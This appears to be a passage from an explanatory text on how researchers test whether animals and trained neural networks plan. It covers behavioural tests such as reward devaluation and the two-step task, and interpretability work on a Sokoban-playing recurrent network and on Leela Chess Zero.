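Once researchers have settled on a criterion for a plan, they can start testing without access to the system's internals. The usual method is to change the task after training and compare the response with what simpler systems would do. The grid with the wall makes these predictions definite. The agent starts at A4, the goal is at E4, and the wall in column C has gaps only at C1 and C6. The table compares three agents. The first is a planner that searches a map that is always up to date. The second follows fixed values it learned in training. The third has only a reflex, and takes a step if it reduces the straight-line distance to the goal.

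| Change | Planner | Stored values | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal moves to D2 | Uses the top gap, arrives in seven steps | Goes to E4 | Stops at B2, behind the wall |
| C6 closes | Uses the top gap, arrives in ten steps | Moves back and forth around B6 | Stops at B4, as before |
| The reward at E4 becomes worthless | Does not go there | Goes to E4 | Sets off for E4, stops at B4 |
| More time before the first move | Improves until it has the best route | No change | No change |

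### Loopholes in the four tests

Moving the goal tests for planning only if the wall is in the way of the new position. If the goal moves to A1, the reflex goes straight up column A and arrives in three steps, as fast as the planner. Even with the wall in the way, a policy that receives the goal's position as an input and has practised with many goals could pass using stored values. The grid's 26 open squares give only 650 pairs of start and goal, or 15,600 cases if one other square is also closed, and a neural network could plausibly learn a good response to every one. Passing is strong evidence of planning only if the possible changes far outnumber those that training could have covered.

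When the usual route closes, the judge should score the first attempt, because an agent that keeps learning will eventually find the detour. A planner may also do badly at first. If it doesn't discover that C6 is closed until it reaches B6, it has to turn round, and the trip takes fourteen steps instead of ten. A judge who only counted steps might miss that the planner then went directly to the other gap.

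Devaluing the reward is the traditional test in animal psychology. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe the procedure in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. Experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and let the animal press the levers again without delivering any food. An animal that represents which flavour each lever produces should avoid the lever for the flavour paired with illness. An animal that has stored only how rewarding each lever was should press both equally. Withholding food prevents the animal from learning from the pellets during the test, and using two levers controls for a general loss of appetite.

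Animals typically pass this test early on but can fail it after extensive training. The same lever press can start as a choice based on its outcome and become a habit, so the result depends on when the animal is tested.

Testers also need a way to tell a network with fixed weights that the reward has changed. If they use a type of signal that appeared in training, such as a hunger level, the network may have a stored response to it. If the type of signal is entirely new, even a planner may be unable to use it.

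### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment yields little data from each animal. Neuroscientists wanted to test the same question over hundreds of choices, so many adopted the two-step task.

On each trial, the subject first chooses between actions A and B. A usually leads to the red state and B to the blue state, but on a random 30 per cent of trials this is reversed, which is called a rare transition. In each state, the subject chooses between two further actions and then may or may not get a reward. The chance of reward for each of these four actions drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there is always something to learn.

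The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in the blue state and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and tends to choose it again. A planner credits the blue state and, since B is the usual way there, tends to switch to B. In numbers, let every value start at 0.5 and let each update move a value halfway towards the outcome. The model-free learner now values A at 0.75 and B at 0.5. The planner values the blue state at 0.75 and works out the actions from that:

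A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Researchers therefore look for an interaction in which a reward makes the subject more likely to repeat its choice after a common transition but less likely after a rare one. They cannot rely on the score, because both strategies earn about the same. When Akam and colleagues simulated each strategy with its best settings, the planner earned a reward on 55.7 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, against 50 per cent for choosing at random.

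### Model-free learners with the planner's signature

Such a small benefit from planning is a problem for animal studies because it gives an animal no reason to make the effort. Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version with clearer incentives. Common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time, and each state has a single action. One state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, a planner gets a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials, compared with 59.4 per cent for the model-free learner.

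But in this version the model-free learner also shows the planner's signature, even though its updates ignore which transition occurred, because of the preferences it had before the trial. Suppose it picks the better action half the time. A good choice leads to a common transition and a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a bad choice does so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so 80 per cent of the rewards after common transitions follow good choices. For rare transitions the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.16, so only 20 per cent of those rewards follow good choices. The learner tends to choose well when it already values the better action much more highly, and badly when its two values are close. After a reward, it is therefore more likely to repeat its choice if the transition was common, because it is more likely to have strongly preferred that action already.

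Earlier researchers had suggested correcting for this by adding a variable to the analysis for whether the choice was the better one, which absorbs the effect of the prior preference. In the simulations, this removed the false signature from the model-free learner and left the planner's signature about a third weaker. When the chances of reward drifted rather than swapped, the variable also had to reflect how much better the choice was. The problem is so slight in the original task that Akam and colleagues see no implications for the existing human studies.

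The correction does not help with learners that represent the task differently. One of these, the "reward-as-cue" learner, uses the last outcome as a signal for the next choice. Through ordinary model-free updates, it learns to choose A after a reward in the red state or no reward in the blue state, and B after a reward in the blue state or no reward in the red state. These four fixed habits produce the same signature as a strong planner. Analysing the influence of earlier trials distinguishes the two, because only the most recent trial affects this learner, whereas earlier trials continue to influence a planner with gradually declining force.

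A "latent-state" learner is much harder to tell apart from a planner. It estimates which state is currently the good one and has a fixed response for each possibility. If it starts from even odds, one reward in the red state raises the probability that red is good to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent (ignoring the small chance of a swap in between). It never works out where an action leads, but it earns about as much as the planner, and its choices look almost the same even over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a person in the original task completes about 200 trials.

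They suggest several remedies, such as limiting training, since these habits probably take a long time to learn, or also using recordings of brain activity. The most useful one for testing AI is to change the transitions as well as the rewards, so that A sometimes starts leading mostly to the blue state. This breaks the fixed link between where the last reward was and the best next choice. A latent-state learner would then need a more complicated set of states to keep up, while a planner only has to relearn where the actions lead.

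Most of the human results probably don't come from such habits, because the subjects received an explanation of the task and had little practice. Conversely, a planner that chooses between whole sequences of actions may look model-free in this test. It is debatable whether the latent-state learner has no model at all. Akam and colleagues call its representation a form of world model, although it does not predict what follows from an action.

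### Apes, ravens and the value of a tool

In 2006, Mulcahy and Call reported that orangutans and bonobos save tools for future use. The apes first learned to use a particular tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Later, with the apparatus out of reach, they chose between that tool and three useless objects, left the room, and returned an hour or more later, when they could use the apparatus. In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath reported similar results for ravens, which chose a stone that worked an apparatus in one task and a bottle cap that a person would exchange for food in another. Both teams concluded that the animals planned.

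Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put simulated animals through the same procedures. They stored two kinds of value: v(S→B), for performing behaviour B in situation S, and w(S), for being in situation S. If B leads from S to a new situation S′, the values change by

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is an inborn value, 6 for the main food reward, and α is the learning rate, 0.2. The probability of a behaviour was proportional to e^v, so the animal usually chose the option with the highest value but sometimes tried others. The two stored quantities correspond closely to Q and V in reinforcement learning.

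The term w(S′) lets value pass back from the food to the tool. Suppose a raven practises picking up a stone, seeing the apparatus and using the stone to get food. Let v start at 1, as in the simulations, and w at 0, and ignore the small cost of each action. On the first run, picking up the stone leads only to an apparatus that has no value yet, so v for picking it up falls to 0.8. The food then raises the value of the apparatus to 1.2, so from the second run on, picking up the stone leads to something valuable. After eight successful runs, the minimum for the ravens' stone task, v for picking it up is 3.1. After 35, the number for the bottle cap, it is almost 6. A small immediate treat has a value of only 2, so the simulated raven leaves it and takes the tool, which looks like self-control.

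Without w, the simulated animals never learned to prefer the tool, and took the small treat instead. The long delay, which makes the real behaviour so impressive, matters little in the model because the values are long-term memories.

With the same learning settings throughout, the simulations reproduced the main patterns. The animals chose the right object at rates well above chance, and the ravens did better than the apes, plausibly because they had practised more and had learned that the other objects were useless. The ravens' performance also dipped when a small treat was among the options, then became nearly perfect when they could use the chosen object at once. But the simulated ravens did worse than the real ones with the stone, and their performance dipped too little with the bottle cap. Lind acknowledges that nobody knows what values the real animals started with, which makes exact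 comparisons difficult.

In reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi, who credit the animals with planning, define flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently sense, in tasks for which it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated animals do this when they take a tool to get food that is out of sight, so either the simulated animals plan too or the definition is too loose.

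Mulcahy and Call's own defence was a control experiment in which apes new to the study received a reward for bringing back the right tool, but didn't have to use it. They argued that these apes should have done just as well if simple conditioning explained the earlier results, but the apes brought the right tool back on only 2 of 16 trials. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this experiment, so a learner might well have failed to pick it up. That is reasonable, but the simulation also fitted worst here, predicting more successes than the apes achieved. Increasing the simulation's penalty for carrying the tool would narrow the gap, though an adjustment made after seeing the result is not very convincing.

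Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning in these two studies. The conclusion does not extend to food-storing birds such as jays, whose behaviour is beyond the model's scope. In both studies, correct choices still earned food during nearly all the tests, so the animals could keep learning. A better experiment would make the food unattractive after training and then offer the tools without rewarding any choice. An animal relying on stored values would still favour the tool, while one that represented the food should lose interest in the tool.

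### Extra time in Sokoban

The best-known behavioural evidence from trained networks is that the DRC network solves more Sokoban levels when it gets extra computation before its first move. Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its input stayed the same during those steps, so it gained no new information. On medium-difficulty levels, its solve rate rose by about 5 per cent, whereas a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

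Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give the more precise figure of 4.7 per cent for showing the network the first observation ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure for six extra steps and reports a slight decline beyond sixteen. The effect itself seems reliable, since Bush and colleagues also found an improvement with up to five extra steps, on both medium and hard levels.

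The gain seems to come from avoiding premature pushes. On levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, without them it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The gain was also larger on levels with longer solutions.

The network sometimes delays without any intervention. It walks in a small loop back to the same square without touching a box, although each step loses 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops and found that most began in the first five steps of a level. They tested whether the loops were just clumsy movement. Forcing the network to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with standing still for the same number of steps, the network then took the same path as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps on at least 60 per cent of levels. They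 also trained versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These versions stood still in place of many of their loops, and the total time spent looping or standing still stayed roughly constant.

The training reward gave the network an incentive to behave this way. A two-step loop loses it 0.2 points and finishing a level earns it 10, so a loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by two percentage points. Most of the loops come at the start of a level, though, so it would be an overstatement to say that the network pauses before hard decisions in general. It also walks in loops after making a level unsolvable, when extra computation can't help.

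If a network does better when given more time, it is doing useful computation during the delay, but the improvement doesn't show what it computes. In the grid with the wall, the start received its value only on the eighth sweep. A network that carried out such sweeps internally would also benefit from waiting, without representing any sequence of moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions an A\* search had to examine, which suggests that the network works differently from A\*.

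A network that gains nothing from extra time might still plan. On medium levels, the benefit of extra time appeared early in training and then slowly declined, perhaps because the network had learned when to take the time it needed. Testing only the finished network could therefore underestimate how much it depends on extra computation.

### Foraging in ForageWorld

In Sokoban, the player sees the whole puzzle, but Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied agents that see only a small part of their surroundings. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid, and the agent sees an area of 9 by 11 squares around itself. The agent receives more reward when its health, food, water and energy are above half. The agents were recurrent networks that were trained with model-free methods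 and had no explicit world-model module.

In each new arena, the agents first explored in widening loops and then began to return directly to places where they had found food. The layouts were new and the weights were fixed, so the agents must have learned the locations during the episode and kept them in their activations. Networks without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died sooner, which confirms that the task requires memory. But remembering where the food is and walking towards it requires no more look-ahead than the reflex in the grid.

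Simmons-Edler and colleagues also analysed 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit. The agents preferred patches they had visited more recently and where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. They may have compared the likely outcomes of visiting each patch, but a learned attraction to patches with these features would produce the same statistics. The researchers dated each choice to 50 steps before the agent ate, so an agent that wandered into a patch by chance would count as having chosen it.

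The most striking evidence is that a simple decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its activations, more accurately than a baseline derived from the agent's average movement. The decoder may need only the agent's present position to do this. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go further east, so it will probably be further west in 50 steps. The activations contained the present position because the researchers also trained the agents to report where they were relative to their starting point.

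Without that second objective, the decoder did no better than chance, yet the agents' movement patterns hardly changed. They did perform worse in large arenas, so a sense of position was probably useful to them. Still, most of the behaviour that looked planned survived without the representation that was supposed to reveal the planning. (A plan could survive in a form that a linear decoder cannot read, but then the decoder is no evidence for it either.)

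ForageWorld therefore provides good evidence of memory and flexible behaviour, but does not show whether the agent plans or relies on learned habits that use memory. The study did not alter the agent's activations to see whether its route changed, or block a known route. A more decisive experiment would let an agent find two food patches and then see a long wall go up in front of the nearer one, making the other quicker to reach. The test would come when the agent next got hungry, out of sight of the wall. If it plans, it should head directly for the farther patch. If it simply goes to the nearest remembered food, it would head for the nearer patch and change course only when it reached the wall.

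### What passing and failing can settle

A behavioural test can exclude a rival explanation if that rival predicts a different result. For example, moving the goal to D2 excludes the fixed values and the reflex. The test cannot exclude rivals that nobody has thought of, and the latent-state learner shows how well such a rival may do. The judge should therefore build the most capable rivals that work without a plan and test them before testing the system, as Lind did and as Akam and colleagues did. This is comparatively easy for AI systems, and the rivals can have exactly the same training tasks and observations as the system.

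Failing a test is also limited evidence that an agent doesn't plan. An agent that walks to a closed gap may have planned with an outdated map. If it still fails after it has clearly received the new information and had time to use it, it is much less likely to be planning.

No behavioural test can show when the computation took place. A table with the right response to all 15,600 cases in the small grid would act exactly like a planner there, so more trials in that grid could not distinguish the two. Larger and stranger variations make such a table less plausible, but only examining the system's internals can show which later steps, if any, the system represents.

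## Looking for a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban

Two research teams have searched DRC networks for representations of future moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read these moves from the activations, and Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out how the weights produce the representations. The teams used separately trained networks of the same design, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two studies of one network would be, although one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, belongs to both teams.

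In Sokoban, the player pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull a box, push two at once, or push one into a wall. A box in a corner therefore stays there for good, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the player earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

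### How the network is built

Each layer updates its 32 numbers per square using *kernels*, small sets of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Each kernel covers a three-by-three area, so a square's new numbers depend on the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The three layers update in turn, and they repeat this three times before each move, making nine updates. The network also keeps its numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation it started before an earlier move.

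The one shortcut is that each layer also computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back into every square, so a little information can cross the board at once.

Bush and colleagues trained their network with a model-free method for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. The training did not require it to predict its own future moves.

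### Choosing what to look for

A researcher has to guess how a plan might be stored before looking for it. Bush and colleagues reasoned that what happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on the squares around it, so a network might store its plan square by square. For each square, they chose to look for the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction in which the player will next step onto it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

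The correct values depend on what the network does later, so the researchers let it play each level to the end and then labelled every earlier moment. If a box goes from B2 through C2 to D2 and stays there, B2 and C2 start with the label "right". B2 changes to "never" once the box has left, unless another box will pass through later.

They then trained probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe takes as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. For each of the five answers, it multiplies these numbers by 32 weights and adds up the results, then outputs the answer with the highest total. It has only 160 weights, too few to compute a Sokoban solution itself.

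Boxes never leave most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often a given answer is correct with the share of true cases the probe finds. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the average over the five answers, so each direction counts as much as "never". The last column is the baseline, a probe of the same kind that is given the contents of the board instead of the network's activations.

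| What the probe predicts | Squares it sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will leave | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Direction a box will leave | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Direction of the player's next step onto the square | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Direction of the player's next step onto the square | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

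The network's activations contain far more information about future pushes than the visible contents of the same squares do. Expanding the input from one square to nine also improves the probes on activations much less than it improves the baseline, which uses the visible contents. This suggests that the network stores its prediction for each square at that square.

The network could instead store its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes on a whole layer at once to predict actions up to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the smallest ones, but they did only a little better than a baseline that took the board as input. The network therefore doesn't seem to store a numbered list of moves, at least not in a form that a simple probe can read. Its map shows which way each box will go, but often doesn't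 show which push comes first.

### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues designed levels to make the routes easy to see, then applied the probes after every round of updates to get a series of pictures of the map. Arrows appear near the boxes and extend towards the targets, while others start at the targets and extend back towards the boxes. Several routes grow at the same time. Computer scientists call working from both ends *bidirectional search*, and it is often efficient because each half covers only part of the distance.

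The network also drops routes that would fail. In one level, the arrows first show a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. This is the shortest route, but the box would block the corridor and keep the player from getting behind it to make the final pushes. A few rounds later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, and later lead one of the boxes to a different target. These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, one of the three conditions in the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use.

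Changing the walls during play is a harder test. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another way. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network took it in three of five examples and kept to the old route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. The slime mould model never takes a shortcut that opens late.

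The speed of the process also fits the idea that routes grow a few squares at a time. The researchers built levels in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target seals off a corridor with another box at its end. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the network needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps of standing still to solve at least half of the levels, or about one extra step for every four squares added.

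Most of this evidence consists of selected examples, and Bush and colleagues call it qualitative. It shows that the network can revise a route, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

### Changing the plan

The arrows might still be a by-product, like a commentary that has no effect on the game. To find out, Bush and colleagues changed them and watched what the player did. The weights that a probe uses to read an arrow can also write one. If g is the list of 32 activations at a square and w is the list of weights for "left", the total for "left" is w·g. Adding w to the activations changes it to

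w·(g + w) = w·g + w·w

Since w·w is always positive, the total for "left" rises.

The informative results are the player's moves and the arrows on unedited squares. If the probe then reported "left" at the edited square, that would prove nothing, because the arithmetic guarantees a higher total for "left" there.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which a box can go to its target by a short route or a long one. The network normally takes the short way. Inside the network's internal representation of the level, they marked every square of the short way "never" and put one arrow at the start of the long way. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the experiment using random lists of weights of about the same size.

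| Layer changed | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked better than random ones in every comparison. But random weights succeeded surprisingly often, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the player along the long one. Their results also varied greatly from one random set to the next. The weakest result is for box routes in layer 1, where the probe weights succeeded in 56 per cent of cases and random ones in 32 per cent.

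Leaving out the "never" marks made the interventions less successful, especially for the player's path. Interventions on the player's path therefore seem to work largely by closing the short path, and less by directing the player onto the long one. Interventions on box routes depend more on the arrows.

Damage to the network is much less likely to explain an improvement than a worse route, so Bush and colleagues also used 200 corridor levels that the network could not solve without extra time. They wrote a single arrow on the square at the corridor's entrance, showing the player stepping in. With this change in layer 2, the network became very good at solving these levels because it pushed the first box aside instead of sealing the corridor. An arrow for the first box had no more effect in layer 2 than a random change, but it worked well in layer 3. Apparently the network checks for conflicts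 between the player's path and the box's route somewhere around layer 2, and later layers can still change the box's route.

### Reading the plan from single channels

A probe combines 32 numbers, so it doesn't show which of them the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the numbers one at a time. They call the map of one of these numbers across all squares a *channel*. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and the researchers inspected each one by hand.

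Many channels could be read without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. The researchers call the channels that hold such information *path channels*. The table lists all the groups of channels and the results of an experiment in which the researchers edited a group to try to change the player's next move to one they had chosen.

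| Group | Channels | What the channels mark | Player took the chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction a box will leave the square | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | Direction the player will leave the square | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Several directions together | – |
| Next move, local | 4 | The next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Next move, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole board | 99.7% |
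| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern | – |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. The channels closest to the output have the highest scores, which is unsurprising because the last part of the network reads the next move from them. These high scores show that the researchers had found the channels that control the next move, but not that those channels follow a plan. The 86.3 per cent score for box movement is more important because the box-movement channels also hold pushes many steps away. The score for player movement is low partly because the player-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

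Taufeeque and colleagues ran the same experiment with probes and concluded from the lower scores that probes find representations that predict the behaviour but don't cause it. This is convincing for the player's movement, where a probe scored only 20.7 per cent, but less so for the boxes, where the probe's 82.5 per cent was close to the channels' 86.3.

They also tested whether the path channels need to keep information from one update to the next. Before each update, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the other channels. The channel could then still respond to the board but not retain its own earlier values.

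| Channels without memory | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The comparison between the two groups of 37 matters most because it rules out the number of channels as the explanation. The path channels hold information that the network needs later. But the fall of 10.5 per cent means that the other channels matter too, and more than half of those have no label.

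The path channels also explain how the map can handle order. Some represent pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, and others represent pushes from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box has to cross a square to the right and a second box has to cross it downwards later. The short-term "right" channel represents the first push, and the long-term "down" channel represents the second. Once the first box has passed, its "right" signal disappears and stops blocking the short-term "down" channel, which then represents the second push. The channels therefore form a rough schedule rather than a numbered list, which fits the failure of the probes for individual future actions.

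### How routes grow and disappear

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the kernels that connect these channels. They found weights for five operations.

Kernels that process the picture of the board start a route by activating a few squares beside each box and each target. Other kernels extend the route. In the "right" channel, one passes activation to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box, and another passes it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. The researchers call these *plan extension kernels*, and they are the partial world model in the network's weights.

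A route can also turn, because some kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The kernels that extend routes pass these values along too. If a route from a box runs into a wall, the negative value travels back towards the box and erases the route square by square.

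The last operation is competition. When two directions are active on the same square, each weakens the other, and the stronger one usually eliminates the weaker. This happens only in the short-term channels, so it doesn't interfere with a push planned for later.

The researchers tested the last two operations directly. In one level, they made the negative values at a wall positive. The network then kept the route and tried to connect it straight through the wall. They repeated this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a route had faded beside a negative value. The change stopped the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where competition also produces negative values. In another level, they removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" compete, and both routes stayed active.

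### A route that is extended, blocked and replaced

This small example leaves out most of the real network's detail. The box is at B2 and must reach the target at D4. The board's edge also acts as a wall.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | | box | | | wall |
| 3 | | | wall | wall | |
| 4 | | | | target | |

Suppose that "right" is at first slightly stronger than "down" on the box's square, and that routes and negative values both travel one square per update. The table leaves out dead-end side branches.

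| Update | Route from the box | Route back from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right at B2 | Right at C4 |
| 2 | Right at B2 and C2 | Right at B4 and C4 |
| 3 | Right at B2 and C2, negative at D2 | Down at B3, right at B4 and C4 |
| 4 | Right at B2, negative at C2 and D2 | Down at B2 (still the weaker) and B3, right at B4 and C4 |
| 5 | None | Down at B2 and B3, right at B4 and C4 |

In the third update, the route from the box reaches D2, but the wall at E2 blocks a further push to the right, so D2 becomes negative. This erases C2 in the fourth update. Meanwhile, the route from the target has turned upwards at B4 and reached the box. In the fifth update, "right" disappears from B2 as well, leaving "down" as the direction chosen there. The finished plan is to push the box down twice and then right twice.

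To act on such a plan, the network copies it from the box channels to the player channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. The network fills in the path to that square in the same way. The local next-move channels then pick out the arrow at the player's square, and the pooled next-move channels spread it over the whole board for the output to use.

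Nine updates per move would leave time for all five of these before the first step, but routes in the real network grow more slowly. On a 20-by-20 level, they reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. The network also keeps planning while it acts, so it may start moving before the plan is finished.

### Local operations on an internal map

None of these kernels contains a route, but together they build a plan. Each one takes a square and its neighbours as input and applies the same weights everywhere on the board. In this respect, the kernels resemble the growth rule for a single tube in the slime mould, or the updates that spread value back from the goal in the grid with the wall.

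Unlike the slime mould's rule, the kernels act on a map, not on the route itself. In the example, a player who followed the first route would leave the box in the corner at D2 and lose the level. The network discards that route after a few updates, before the box has moved.

A network can plan even if all its computation is local. A computer running Dijkstra's algorithm also examines one junction and its neighbours at a time. The test should be whether the local steps happen on an internal map that represents actions the system has not yet taken and that the system can revise before acting. The DRC network meets all three conditions.

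(The operations are not perfectly local. The averages and maximums connect distant squares, and the output reads the whole board. But the work of extending and pruning routes seems to depend mainly on the small kernels.)

An account like this should also predict where the network will fail. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, so its kernels only had to be strong enough for short routes. On a 40-by-40 board, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the map by a constant, the network solved the level without further training. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

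The paper is inconsistent about the size of the constant. The main text gives 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 a route gets stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere become chaotic. The researchers also had to replace the output with a small probe for boards of this size, because the original output accepts only the training size. This is still some of the best evidence for the account, because the researchers used their explanation to diagnose the failure and then fixed it.

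### How far the findings reach

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found between 21 and 28 box channels and between 6 and 8 player channels in each network, including both short-term and long-term channels. All four had plan extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The method is only moderately reliable. Tested on the box and player channels they had labelled by hand in the first network, it had an F1 score of 0.74. They did not report repeating the memory and editing experiments on the four new networks, so only the findings about structure have been replicated.

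Bush and colleagues found similar arrows in networks with other numbers of layers and rounds, and in one with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. That last network seems to plan from block to block instead of from round to round. Predictions of box movements improve until about the tenth block, and predictions of the player's movements until about the sixteenth, as if it planned the box movements first. Recurrence is therefore probably not necessary for planning. But all these networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, which makes a map very easy to learn. A network without that layout, such as a language model, might store a plan differently or not learn to form one. The evidence also comes from a single game, apart from some preliminary work on a simple version of Pac-Man.

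In October 2026, Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* reported giving a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asking them whether it forms internal plans. The agents worked without internet access in a research environment called Station. They recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings into which Du and Chung had divided the earlier paper by Bush and colleagues. They did best at finding representations of future actions and worse at changing those representations to alter the network's behaviour, and they missed the finding that routes grow from both ends.

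The study adds nothing new about how the network works, but it modestly supports the probing results, since the agents had to choose their own experiments. It is not an independent replication, because a Stephen Chung at Cambridge is an author of both papers and the original paper may have been in the training data of the language models behind the agents. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the result, because other systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of the findings. The agents missed the two-way growth but found no evidence against it, so the miss is better evidence about the agents than about the network.

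Whether the process counts as search is still open to dispute. Bush and colleagues describe it as closely resembling bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues call it "planning-like" in their abstract. They list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of how actions change them, a way to decide which states to explore next, and a way to choose between the resulting plans. They argue that parts of the network correspond to all four.

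The case that the network plans is strong for the route of a single box, where the network extends possible routes, discards those that fail, and chooses between the rest, but weaker for the puzzle as a whole. A standard Sokoban program searches through complete positions, each recording where the player and every box are, and computes how one push changes what the next can do. The path channels contain no such series of positions. The network can resolve some conflicts between boxes, as when two routes lead to the same target, but nobody has shown that it works through the consequences of pushing the boxes in different orders.

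Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, turning to another and then coming back to the first. Its choice of route can also change for no apparent reason when an obstacle has a slightly different shape or the player starts one square away. The evidence supports the claim that the network plans routes for boxes before it pushes them, but how it combines those routes to solve the whole level remains partly unknown.

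## Checking that the plan decides the action

A network can form a plan and still act against it. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers edited the plan they found in the network, and the player usually took the new route, so the plan influenced the moves. To tell whether the plan decides the action, we also need to know whether something else in the network can outweigh it. The most detailed evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, whose policy network plays strong chess even without its search program.

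It is easy to confuse four claims about such a network:

- Its activations contain information about later moves.
- It uses that information when it chooses a move.
- It obtains the information by comparing alternatives.
- The information determines which move it plays.

Evidence for one of these may be no evidence for the others, so a judge has to test them one by one.

### What the network learns from search

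Leela's policy network gives every legal move a probability and, like AlphaGo Zero's, learns to match the results of a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) explains that the target for each move is its share of the search program's visits. If the program makes 700 visits to one move, 200 to another and 100 to a third, the targets are 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

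The target includes only these proportions, not the replies and counter-replies the search examined. The network could match it by learning which features of a position tend to go with which search results, and would then store the results of many searches in compressed form. It could instead learn to work out some of the later moves itself, or do both.

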